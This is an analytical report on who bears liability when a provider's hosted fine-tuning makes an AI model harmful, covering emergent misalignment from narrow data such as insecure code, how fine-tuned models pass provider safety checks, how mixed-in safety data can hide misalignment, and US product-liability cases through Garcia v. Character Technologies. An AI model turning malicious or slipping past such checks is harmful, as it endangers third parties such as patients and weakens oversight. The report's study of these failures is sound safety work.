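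Indirect evidence suggests that emergently misaligned models pass these checks. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o in 2026, well after both companies had started testing finished models. Outside researchers can fine-tune GPT-4o only through a hosted service, so their misaligned models passed the host's checks unless the host waived them for research.

### Reading the file for harmful words

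Screening the training data is even harder. Betley's insecure-code file contained programming requests and code, with nothing violent, sexual, hateful or related to self-harm, so Microsoft would have no reason to block it under its four categories. Adding a category for insecure code wouldn't be enough, because it would also block the classroom version of the file, which has the same replies but is far less dangerous.

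Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca, two popular collections of everyday questions and answers, using versions without any safety-related questions. In all four combinations of model and data, the model became substantially more likely to carry out unsafe requests. Earlier work that Fraser's team reviews found that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage, and a content filter would have no reason to flag that formatting.

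The same screening can block data that a customer legitimately needs. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Ayala (2025) asked about a job that had failed the data check for violence. Ayala's organisation was training a classifier and said that the flagged examples were essential to it. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to change the filters on its deployed models, but this did not affect the check on training data. This is one customer's account, and the thread shows no reply, but it fits how the check works, because the system measures how violent the text is rather than what the model would learn from it.

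Screening training examples is even less likely to catch problems in reinforcement fine-tuning, because the customer's scoring method may teach the model harmful behavior even when no example is harmful. Microsoft (2026) extended reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini to at least 13 of its cloud regions in April. As more customers use it, the provider has to rely more on testing the fine-tuned models.

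Some customers also try to evade the checks, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that both their data and the finished model can look harmless.

### How much a passing score is worth

The Canadian study also found that safety scores are unstable, which is a further problem. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a side experiment, this produced 150 versions. They gave each version the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and scored it by the share it carried out. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained with the same data and settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending only on the seed.

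Scores also varied when the team tested the same model repeatedly, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote a racist tirade on another. A large hosted model might behave more steadily, since these models were small and another AI model did the scoring, but the team also saw wide variation in GPT-4o mini.

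Such variation matters most near a threshold. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that fails more than five. A model that would fail 6% of such questions in the long run passes about 44% of the time, while one that would fail 4% is blocked about 21% of the time. Asking more questions and repeating the test would reduce both kinds of error. These numbers are invented because neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's description of the checks gives the real ones or an error rate.

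One forum report may describe a wrongly blocked model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer says that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety check, although an earlier version trained on the same file with the same seed and settings had passed. The file paired questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. This single anecdote suggests that the result can depend on changes at OpenAI as well as on the customer's data.

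Customers complain at once when a provider wrongly blocks their model, but a harmful model that passes the checks may go unnoticed until it hurts someone who isn't a customer and has no say in how strict the checks are. A provider that thinks only of its customers will therefore tend to make the checks too lenient, unless it expects to pay for some of the injuries.

An average can also hide the worst answers. When Fraser's team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the resulting models were safer on the usual measure because they carried out fewer unsafe requests than the original. The log shows that OpenAI's evaluation finished and the model became available. The version trained on Dolly complied with few unsafe requests, but when it did produce abusive content, the content included insults and threats that the team hadn't seen from the original, such as a threat to kill someone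 for voting.

The most practical way to improve these tests may be to put the questions in the format of the customer's training data. On the standard questions, Dubiński's GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code misbehaved less than 0.4% of the time, so a test of 100 questions would show no bad answers at least two-thirds of the time. With answers laid out like code, a test of the same size would find about 22 bad answers. The provider already has the training file, so it can copy the format without asking the customer.

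Customers' own tests don't necessarily fill these gaps. Microsoft offers a tool for comparing fine-tuned models, with nine kinds of test for qualities such as factual accuracy, tone and valid formatting. Microsoft says in its transparency note that the tool doesn't support risk and safety metrics. The publisher's summariser could therefore pass every test and still produce violent or deceitful text. To check for that, the publisher would need to know about Microsoft's separate safety evaluation service and have a reason to use it on a summariser.

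### Internal features and safer training

A provider can also check a model's internal activity instead of its answers. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found at OpenAI responded to small amounts of bad data before ordinary tests did, so it might flag a customer whose otherwise sound file contains one bad batch. A customer can't run this check on a closed model, because it requires access to the weights.

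The main uncertainty is how often the feature would raise a false alarm. Wang's team compared models they had trained for the study, not real customer jobs. A publisher that fine-tunes a model to write crime novels with morally dubious characters might activate the feature without making the model harmful. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentions internal features in its account of the checks. For now, a raised reading seems a better reason to test a model more closely than to block it.

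Providers can also try to prevent the damage during training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* lists adding safety data as one approach. The provider mixes examples of good behaviour, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests, into the customer's file. The model then learns from both sets of examples, which makes it less likely to stop refusing such requests.

OpenAI may already do something like this. In Qi's 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but two years later, fine-tuning on the same datasets made GPT-4o mini less willing to carry out harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added protection, either during training or when the model answers, but they couldn't tell which. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two models also differ.

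Adding safety data can make a provider's standard test less reliable, because good examples can hide misalignment without removing it, as they did in Dubiński's experiments. A provider that mixed in refusals could make its own test easier to pass without making the customer's product safer to the same degree. The threats from GPT-4o mini are consistent with this.

Changing the answers in the training file is more drastic. In a side experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained Llama on answers it had written itself. It lost far less of its safety than when it trained on the original answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before. This suggests that the new content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, caused most of the safety loss. Replacing the answers isn't much use as a remedy, because customers pay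 for fine-tuning to teach a model answers it wouldn't have written.

The evidence is better for using a smaller learning rate against emergent misalignment, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, and for Wang's brief retraining on good examples. Either measure changes the model, so the provider would need to run its safety test afterwards, and the customer would need to check that the summaries are still good.

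## Liriano v. Hobart: makers' liability for products altered by others

If a harmful model passes a provider's checks and injures someone, the provider will probably argue that it supplied a sound model and the customer made it harmful. American courts have heard this argument for decades from makers of industrial machines whose buyers removed a safety guard. In New York, it can defeat a claim that the machine was badly designed, but the maker may still be liable for failing to warn about the alteration. The argument also assumes that the maker no longer has the machine, whereas the provider of a hosted model still has the model.

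### The hole in the safety gate

The defence goes back to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many state courts follow. Under that section, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold" (quoted in a decision in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a collection for law students). In a negligence claim, the maker can use the same facts to argue that the alteration was a superseding cause.

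New York applied the idea strictly in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980), an opinion by Chief Judge Cooke. Gerald Robinson, aged 17, had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic moulding machine closed on his hand. Reed-Prentice had built the machine with a gate over the moulds, and with switches that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord, and the gate left no opening for the cord. So the company cut a hole about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, and Robinson's hand went through it.

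Reed-Prentice knew what its customer was doing. Its representatives had seen two identical machines with the same holes shortly before the sale. The plant manager had also asked a salesman for a gate that would suit the work, but the company refused to change its design. According to expert evidence, a $200 control that kept both of the operator's hands busy would have made the $28,000 machine safe for this job. The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to Plastic Jewel.

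The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed the verdict. It held that a manufacturer owes no damages, in strict liability or negligence, when someone substantially alters a product after it "leaves the possession and control of the manufacturer" and the alteration causes the injury. The maker's duty is to ensure that the machine is safe when sold. Reed-Prentice could foresee the hole, but the court thought this irrelevant because Plastic Jewel had deliberately bypassed a safety feature to meet its production needs. Cooke feared that a wider duty would make manufacturers pay for every injury involving their products. He conceded that the result was hard on Robinson, since workers' compensation law often prevents an injured employee from suing the employer.

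Judge Fuchsberg dissented. He would have held Reed-Prentice liable for negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it, as when an adult gives a boy a loaded gun. He also thought the company should have warned the workers about the hole. The majority did not discuss warnings, which helped Luis Liriano eighteen years later.

### The meat grinder without its guard

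Liriano was also 17. In September 1993, a week into a job in a grocery store's meat department, he was feeding meat into a grinder when it caught his hand, and he lost the hand and lower forearm. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard that kept fingers away from the grinding mechanism. Three rivets held the guard on for more than thirty years, until the store, Super Associated, removed it a few weeks before the accident, according to *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), an article by Bowbeer and Killoran, two lawyers who disagreed with the outcome.

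Hobart had learned that a significant number of buyers were removing the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings about this on its grinders. The grinder that injured Liriano was made the year before and had no warning. The trial judge dismissed his design claim but let a jury decide whether Hobart should have warned him, and the jury found for Liriano. On appeal, the federal court asked New York's Court of Appeals whether a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn when Robinson's rule would bar a design claim.

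In 1998 New York's Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about the dangers of altering its product. It reasoned that a designer can't consider every alteration buyers might make, whereas a warning costs little and raises a narrower question, chiefly whether the danger was foreseeable and a warning would have worked. New York manufacturers already had to warn of foreseeable misuse, and the court saw no real difference between misusing a product and altering it. It added that a manufacturer is in the best position to learn what buyers in general do to its product. But a manufacturer needn't warn people of a danger that is obvious or that they already know about.

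The case then returned to the federal court, where Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the Second Circuit answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the same thing. A driver who can see the mountain learns nothing from a "steep grade" sign but can still learn from one that points to a flatter road. Likewise, a worker may know that a grinder can take off a hand but not know that it comes with a guard, or that he can ask for one.

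Hobart also objected that Liriano had no proof that a label would have prevented the accident. The Second Circuit held that he didn't need any. If a failure to warn is careless because it tends to cause a particular kind of injury, and that injury happens, a jury may infer that the failure caused it unless the defendant produces evidence against that. Bowbeer and Killoran complain that the court ignored good reasons to doubt the inference. Liriano couldn't read English, and an earlier label telling users to keep their fingers out had already gone missing from the machine. These objections would carry less weight if the warning were an email to a business about to fine-tune a model.

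The first jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to Super, and a retrial on Liriano's own fault assigned one-third to him. If the first split applies to the remaining two-thirds, Hobart bore about 3.3% of the fault and Super about 63.3%. These figures suggest that a provider whose only fault was failing to warn might bear a small share, though one jury's figures are weak evidence of what another would do. Under joint and several liability, the provider could still have to pay the full award.

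A similar claim failed in March 2024 in Khusenov v. Prokraft. *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (Winston & Strawn, 2024) describes how a butcher's apprentice lost an arm in a grinder after his co-workers had removed the guard to work faster. His design claim failed because the machine had been safe when sold, and his warning claim failed because he should have known of the danger from common sense. The patient in the fine-tuning example would have a better answer on the warning, because a wrong dose in a tidy medical summary doesn't look dangerous the way an open grinder does.

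### Safety features that come off or wear out

Robinson's rule protects the maker of a machine that was safe when sold, so an injured person can try to show that the safety feature was inadequate from the start. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1985), a roll of paper fell from a raised pallet onto a forklift driver whose overhead guard was missing. The manufacturer had sold the forklift with a detachable guard. The New York Appellate Division contrasted the detachable guard with the hole in Robinson's gate, which had permanently destroyed a safety feature and could not have been meant to make the machine more versatile or easier to clean.

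The New York Court of Appeals agreed in 1986 that a trial was needed on whether a forklift with a removable guard was reasonably safe. It later said more generally in Liriano that a person can recover damages if the maker purposely built the product so that people could use it without the safety feature.

Fine-tuning is like the forklift in that customers buy it for its versatility. The provider designs the service so that customers' data can change how the model behaves, including behaviour that came from safety training. The comparison is limited because OpenAI and Microsoft both try to block fine-tuned models that have become unsafe, so neither can fairly be accused of selling a model for use without its safeguards. A claimant would have to argue instead that the provider sells a process it knows may weaken those safeguards.

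A better comparison is *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc.* (2014), in which a plastic shield broke in normal use. Judge Abdus-Salaam described a post-hole digger with a shield around part of its rotating shaft. A farmer's regular digging pushed the shield into the ground until it broke. After about four years he took it off, and he didn't buy a $40 replacement because he expected that one to break too. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, lost an arm when the shaft caught her jacket.

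The jury awarded her about $8.8 million and put 35% of the fault on the distributor, 30% on the manufacturer, 30% on the farmer, 3% on her stepfather and 2% on the dealer. The companies relied on Robinson and lost. Abdus-Salaam distinguished a buyer who defeats a working safety feature from one who removes a feature that has already failed. One of the manufacturer's engineers admitted that the shield had sometimes touched the ground in field tests, but the company had never tested whether the shield could withstand that contact. Judge Smith replied in dissent that the digger had been perfectly safe with its shield on, and that juries tend to blame whoever has the money.

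A model's safety training can wear away in a similar way, even when the customer's data are harmless. A claimant could argue that safety training was inadequate from the start if it couldn't withstand ordinary fine-tuning, particularly when the provider had tested only the original model. OpenAI and Microsoft could answer that they do test the fine-tuned model. They could also cite Abdus-Salaam's refusal to accept that every safety device must last as long as the product. For emergent misalignment before February 2025, they could add that they had no warning comparable to a shield hitting the ground in a field test.

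### States that ask what the maker could foresee

In Arizona, unlike under Robinson, an alteration prevents the injured person from recovering only if it was unforeseeable. Anderson v. Nissei, a 1999 decision reprinted by Open Casebook, concerned a bottle-making machine that leaked molten plastic. The plastic hardened into lumps, which workers had to clear at least every fifteen minutes. Guards held on by three small screws got in the way, and someone removed them. Patrick Anderson then reached in for a stuck bottle and lost his right arm.

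A jury set Anderson's damages at $3.25 million and assigned 21% of the fault to the manufacturer, 25% to Anderson and the rest to his employer. The appeals court upheld the verdict and declined to follow Robinson. It thought the guards had been removed so that the machine could do the job it was sold to do, whereas Plastic Jewel had been pursuing its own production goals. The dissenting judge found this distinction artificial because nobody knew who had removed the guards or why.

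A provider would struggle to argue under Arizona's rule that a customer's fine-tuning was unforeseeable, since the purpose of the service is to train models on customers' data. The parties would instead argue about whether the provider could foresee what this kind of data would do to the model.

Missouri's rule is closer to New York's. In Jones v. Ryobi (1994), a printing press crushed Jennifer Jones's hand after someone had removed its guard and disabled the switch that would have stopped it. A distributor's representative testified that nearly 98% of the machines he had come across were missing their safety covers. The federal appeals court still applied Missouri's rule that a seller isn't liable when someone else makes a safe product unsafe, even if the change was foreseeable. But it noted that Jones had no evidence that the manufacturer or distributor had removed the guard or told her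 employer to do so. Who made the alteration therefore matters even under a rule that favours manufacturers, and a hosted provider is most exposed on this point.

### Who alters a hosted model

These decisions all concern physical machines, so they apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. The analogy gives the provider a reasonable defense. The medical publisher chose every example in the file, and the original model was safe to the extent that it would not have given the patient that wrong dose. Similarly, Reed-Prentice's machine could not have injured Robinson with its gate intact. And just as no manufacturer can design a machine that nobody can abuse, no provider can yet offer fine-tuning that works on a customer's data without any risk that the data will make the model harmful.

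The comparison with hosted fine-tuning is difficult because Plastic Jewel cut the hole itself, in its own factory, while Reed-Prentice objected. A provider of hosted fine-tuning advertises the alteration, charges for it and carries it out. The cases would match only if Reed-Prentice had kept the machine, cut the hole to Plastic Jewel's drawing for a fee, and run the machine whenever Plastic Jewel wanted beads.

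Cooke's rule also covers only changes made after the product has left the maker's "possession and control". A hosted model stays with the provider, and only its answers leave, after the fine-tuning is complete. A court asking whether the product was safe when it left the provider's hands could therefore look at the fine-tuned model and treat the customer's alteration as part of how the provider made it.

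The provider might reply that the wording was meant for machines that leave the manufacturer, and that the publisher controlled what mattered, the data and the use. This is a fair point about how to divide the blame, but it is less convincing as a complete defence. One of Cooke's reasons for limiting the manufacturer's duty was that a maker can't follow its product through every link in the chain of distribution, and a provider doesn't have to follow a model that runs on its own computers.

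The customer's purpose may also matter. The defence is strongest when the customer set out to remove the safeguards and hid the evidence, because that customer, like Plastic Jewel, deliberately defeated a safety feature. An honest publisher with one bad batch of data has not bypassed any safety feature and may believe that the safeguards still work.

The developer of an open-weight model is in a position much more like Reed-Prentice's. If a customer fine-tuned GPT-OSS on Amazon's machines, OpenAI could rely on Robinson with some confidence, but Amazon could not.

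Even if the defence fails, the patient still has to prove a defect or a lack of care, and the provider can still ask the jury to put most of the fault on the publisher.

### What a warning would say, and whom it would reach

If a court accepted the provider's defence on design, the patient could still bring a claim over warnings under Liriano. The provider couldn't avoid that claim just by blaming the customer's data. New York Appellate Digest's *Manufacturer's Duty to Warn Extends to Joint Use of Its Product* (2016) summarises a case about valves on Navy ships that needed asbestos packing from another company. New York's Court of Appeals held that the valve maker had to warn of the packing's dangers because the valves could not work without replacement packing. Fine-tuning similarly requires data from somebody else.

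The provider also receives the data before the alteration. In one New York Appellate Division case, a manufacturer had learned that a buyer intended to disable a machine's safety devices, and the court left it for trial to decide whether the manufacturer's warning was adequate. A provider that finds something odd in a file is in much the same position, except that it can refuse to start the job.

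Microsoft and OpenAI already give customers general advice about testing their fine-tuned models. A provider would probably cite Hood v. Ryobi, a 1999 decision under Maryland law, to defend this advice. Wilson Hood had removed the guards from a new saw, and its blade flew off and partly amputated his thumb. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards, but Hood complained that none said the blade could come off. The court held that a warning needn't describe every consequence, and that long lists of dangers make labels harder to read.

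But Hood would have kept his thumb intact if he had done what the labels told him. A publisher could follow OpenAI's advice conscientiously, check hundreds of summaries against the original papers, and never discover that its model had become malicious on other subjects. A more useful warning would state the unexpected danger and then, as the Second Circuit suggested for meat grinders, point to a safer way of working. For example:

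- Training on narrow data can make a model give harmful answers on subjects that the data did not cover.
- Before using the model, ask it questions unrelated to the task, including some in the same format as the training data.
- If it behaves badly, try a smaller learning rate or a short round of training on good examples, then test it again.

The provider would most naturally show this warning on the screen where the publisher starts a training job. The warning would not reach the clinics or the patient, who never deal with the provider, and the patient could do little with it anyway. A doctor could check a dose against a reference book, so the provider might require customers to tell professional users that the tool runs on a fine-tuned model. In Robinson, though, Fuchsberg doubted that a maker could trust a customer to pass on warnings after the customer had shown that it put production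 ahead of safety.

The warning would usually protect the patient only if the publisher acted on it, and no warning would stop a customer who wanted a harmful model. The Second Circuit's approach helps the patient because the provider would have to produce evidence that the publisher would have ignored the warning. The provider's records might contain such evidence, like a customer's habit of dismissing notices or deploying every model automatically.

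A warning may also not be enough when the provider could remove the danger itself. The Hood court acknowledged a concern in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the newer summary of product liability law, that makers of dangerous products might escape liability just by attaching labels. The court applied this concern to ordinary carelessness, not to someone who deliberately unscrews a guard. A publisher that fails to test for a problem it has never heard of seems closer to the careless user. A provider that could run the test cheaply would therefore have trouble justifying a notice that leaves testing to its customers.

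### Warnings after the sale

A maker's duty to warn can continue after the sale. *Post-Sale Duty of a Manufacturer*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, traces this duty to a 1959 case against General Motors over failing power brakes in a 1953 Buick. Some states still don't recognise the duty, but New York does. In Liriano, its Court of Appeals cited the Restatement (Third) and listed several considerations: how serious the danger is, how many incidents people have reported, how burdensome a warning would be, and whether the maker can trace the product.

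Hobart would have had trouble tracing the grinder, which it had originally sold to a different supermarket. By contrast, a hosted provider knows which fine-tuned models it still serves, has an account for each customer, and can write to all of them in an afternoon. The lack of identified injuries favours the provider, though a court might give that less weight than usual because victims would rarely recognise the cause of their injuries.

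Suppose the publisher fine-tuned GPT-4o in late 2024, before the insecure-code result, and was still using the model a year later. If OpenAI had not warned it by then, the patient's lawyer would ask why OpenAI had published its own research on the danger without writing to the customers whose models were at risk.

The provider would not have to warn customers every time somebody found a better precaution. *The Risk of Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, quotes the Restatement's view that a duty to warn after every design improvement would put an "unacceptably great" burden on sellers. Schreiber and Goldstein's gentler training settings are such an improvement. The discovery that training on narrow data can make a model broadly harmful is different because it reveals a danger in models customers already use.

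The Arizona article adds that a manufacturer may sometimes have to do more than warn, such as fitting a safety device to products it has already sold. For a machine maker, this can mean sending engineers to hundreds of factories. An AI provider could run a new safety test on the fine-tuned models it already hosts and suspend the ones that fail, without waiting for customers to respond to a warning.

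## Garcia v. Character Technologies: suppliers of a component

A provider can also argue that it only supplied a part, and that the customer made the product that caused the harm. Under the American component-parts rule, the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied the rule to AI in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a teenager's suicide, and allowed a claim against Google as a supplier to proceed. The rule suits companies that have no control over a part after they supply it, so it would probably protect the provider of a hosted fine-tune less than most suppliers.

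### When a supplier answers for the finished product

Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts gives the standard version of the rule. A supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

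The Supreme Court of Tennessee explained the reasons for the rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after a press crushed a factory worker's hand. Komatsu's presses had infrared safety curtains that stopped the line when anything broke the beam. But the factory's layout put a robot in the path of one curtain, so the line could run only with that curtain off. The court adopted section 5 and quoted the Restatement's explanation that it would be "unjust and inefficient" to make suppliers scrutinise products they had no role in developing. A supplier would need enough expertise to review the decisions of the company already responsible for the whole product.

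Zaza v. Marquess and Nell, a New Jersey decision reprinted by Justia (1996), shows how far the protection goes. Gerardo Zaza was burned at a Maxwell House coffee plant when a tank of hot carbon and water overflowed. A sheet-metal company had built the tank to Maxwell House's specifications for $7,400, with holes for safety devices that Maxwell House then chose not to install. The state's Supreme Court held that the metal company was not liable because the company had no experience with such systems and could not have fitted the devices at its own factory, and because Maxwell House kept complete control of the system. The court said the result could be different if the specifications had been obviously dangerous or the supplier had been substantially involved in designing the whole system. Three of the seven justices would still have required a warning on the tank.

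California's Supreme Court applied similar limits in O'Neil v. Crane (2012), where the makers of valves and pumps for a Navy ship were not liable for asbestos in other companies' products. They would have been liable if their own products had contributed substantially to the harm, or if they had substantially participated in creating a harmful combination. In Ramos v. Brenntag (2016), the same court let a foundry worker sue the companies that had supplied his employer with metals and moulding materials. He said that fumes and dust from these materials, rather than a finished product, had damaged his lungs. The patient in the fine-tuning example could try a similar argument, because the publisher's tool may do little more than display the output of the provider's model.

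In Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries (2019), another case about asbestos on Navy ships, the US Supreme Court was less favourable to manufacturers. It held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part from elsewhere and the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, but no reason to believe that users will realise this. The decision concerns maritime law, so it wouldn't govern the patient's claim, but a court might borrow the test. Fine-tuning seems to meet most of it, but the patient would struggle to show that the combination was likely to be dangerous, since most customers' data won't make a model malicious.

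A supplier can also lose its protection by failing to warn. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a model instruction for California juries, quotes a decision under which a part is sound only if it has no defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. A provider that said nothing about the dangers of narrow training might therefore have supplied a defective part, even if the original model behaved well.

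### The claim against Google

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, aged 14, and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices.

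Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). She rejected a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. Conway therefore decided nothing about what Google had actually done. The following allegations were enough:

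- **Origin of the model:** The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier conversational model, and the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google".
- **Technology:** Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, which its makers developed on Google's architecture.
- **Cloud infrastructure:** From May 2023, Google supplied the specialised chips that ran the model, and without them the app "wouldn't be a product".
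- **Participation:** Through this involvement, Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.
- **Defect and harm:** The integrated model's humanlike behaviour made the app defective and caused Sewell's death.

Conway also said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She contrasted the case with one in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker, and a court had not considered that substantial participation.

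Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in the app, or any substantial role Google had played in integrating one. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson said that Google and Character Technologies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

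In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman fears that the order could make any company strictly liable for harms from products that others build on its model. Companies might then stop letting outsiders build on or customise their models. Goldman admits he lacks the product liability expertise to judge how new the ruling is. The order is also narrower than he suggests, because Garcia alleged much more than access to a model. But his concern seems fair about the cloud services. If renting out chips that a product needs counts as helping to design it, a great many suppliers are participants. According to the Restatement's commentary, technical services do not amount to substantial participation by themselves, so a court with the full evidence might have given the cloud services less weight.

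Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google before a jury decided the case, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlement doesn't establish that Google supplied a component, and the trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, but the patient can use the order as an example of what a complaint has to allege.

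Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Critics of the component-parts rule worry about this situation. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, describes an injured person who loses to the supplier under section 5 and then finds that the maker of the finished product is insolvent. The article still defends the rule, on the ground that insolvency is a risk in most product cases and a supplier shouldn't have to pay just because it has money. That defense is reasonable for a company that sells truck seats, but less persuasive for a provider that still runs the component and earns a fee each time someone uses it.

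### Whether a hosted model is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, so the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts follow section 402A of the older Restatement, which doesn't define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car or a water heater. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. But one Florida trial court had accepted that Lyft's app was a product when a person struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver.

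Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took a similar approach. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the decision to give the characters human mannerisms. She accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the app's design.

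The patient would have to frame the claim as a complaint about design, such as "The provider released a retrained model without testing it outside the customer's task." "The summary gave the wrong dose" is a complaint about information, which courts rarely treat as a product. Goldman thinks the line between the two is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction is hard to apply to fine-tuning because a fault in the weights usually shows only in what the model writes, whereas an age check is a separate feature that a designer can add or leave out.

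Another difference is that Sewell downloaded a finished app, whereas the publisher pays for a training run and then for answers. The provider could compare itself to a laboratory that processes samples on request. The patient could reply that the provider offers the same base models to every customer, and that the Restatement (Third) treats intangible things as products when people distribute and use them much like physical goods. A court might decide that the training is a service but the publisher's tool is a product, because the publisher sells it to clinics in a standard form. The publisher would then face strict liability and the provider only negligence.

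Some scholars oppose strict liability for AI altogether. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, argues that it could discourage companies from deploying systems whose benefits are less visible than their harms. For fine-tuning, the choice between strict liability and negligence may matter less than this debate implies, because strict liability for design and warning defects is close to negligence. The choice would matter most if a court treated broad misalignment as a manufacturing defect.

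The defendants in Garcia also argued that the chatbot's output was speech and that the First Amendment barred all the claims. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. If an appeals court held that such output is speech, claims over what a fine-tuned model writes would be among the most vulnerable to a First Amendment defense.

### A defective part or a sound part misused

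Applying section 5 to a fine-tune requires deciding what the part is. Suppose it is the fine-tuned model, and the finished product is the publisher's search tool. If the model gives malicious answers on subjects outside its training data, it was probably defective before the publisher built it into the tool, and the patient doesn't need to show that the provider helped with the tool.

If the part is the original model and the finished product is the fine-tuned one, the provider integrated the part itself when it trained the model on the publisher's file. On this view, the publisher looks more like a supplier of raw material, and the provider like the manufacturer.

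The provider would prefer to treat the original model as the component and the publisher's tool as the finished product, with the publisher responsible for everything in between. It could cite Betley's comparison models as evidence that the original GPT-4o was sound. A general-purpose component isn't defective merely because a customer can ruin it. Zhang, in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, lends some support, arguing that fine-tuning reconfigures a model's capabilities and that the law is wrong to treat it as ordinary use. If so, the customer is partly a maker. But Zhang's complaint is that legal responsibility doesn't match actual control, and on a hosted service the provider has much of the control.

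The patient has a good answer for models that the provider sells specifically for fine-tuning. Steel sold for welding is defective if it turns brittle when someone welds it properly, even if it was strong in the warehouse. Similarly, a court should judge a model sold for fine-tuning partly by how it behaves afterwards. Garcia made a related allegation that the characters Character.AI's users design rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The argument is somewhat weaker for fine-tuning, because a customer's examples change the model's weights, whereas a user's description of a character does not.

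Whether the provider supplied a defective part depends largely on what was in the customer's file. The part was sound if the model only repeats the publisher's own errors, or if a customer set out to make it harmful. The case for a defect is strongest when an honest customer's narrow or slightly faulty data make the model malicious on unrelated subjects. Even then, the patient may have to name a reasonable alternative design, such as gentler training, which would be hard to do for a model trained before February 2025.

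The provider might compare the training file to the specifications in Zaza, which the metal company could follow because they weren't obviously dangerous. A file full of threats would fail that test, but thousands of examples of insecure code might not. The comparison stops helping the provider once training ends, because a fine-tuned model becomes dangerous on the provider's own computers, where the provider can test it before anyone uses it. The tank in Zaza became dangerous only after it left the metal company, when Maxwell House installed it in its coffee plant without the safety devices.

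### An automated job and a helpful engineer

If a court finds no defect in the part, the patient must show that the provider substantially participated in the integration. According to the Restatement's commentary, quoted by the Supreme Court of Tennessee, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part to perform specifically within the finished product, helps modify that product to accept the part, or plays a substantial role in choosing which part to use. Simply building a part to the buyer's specifications, or providing only technical services or advice about it, is not enough.

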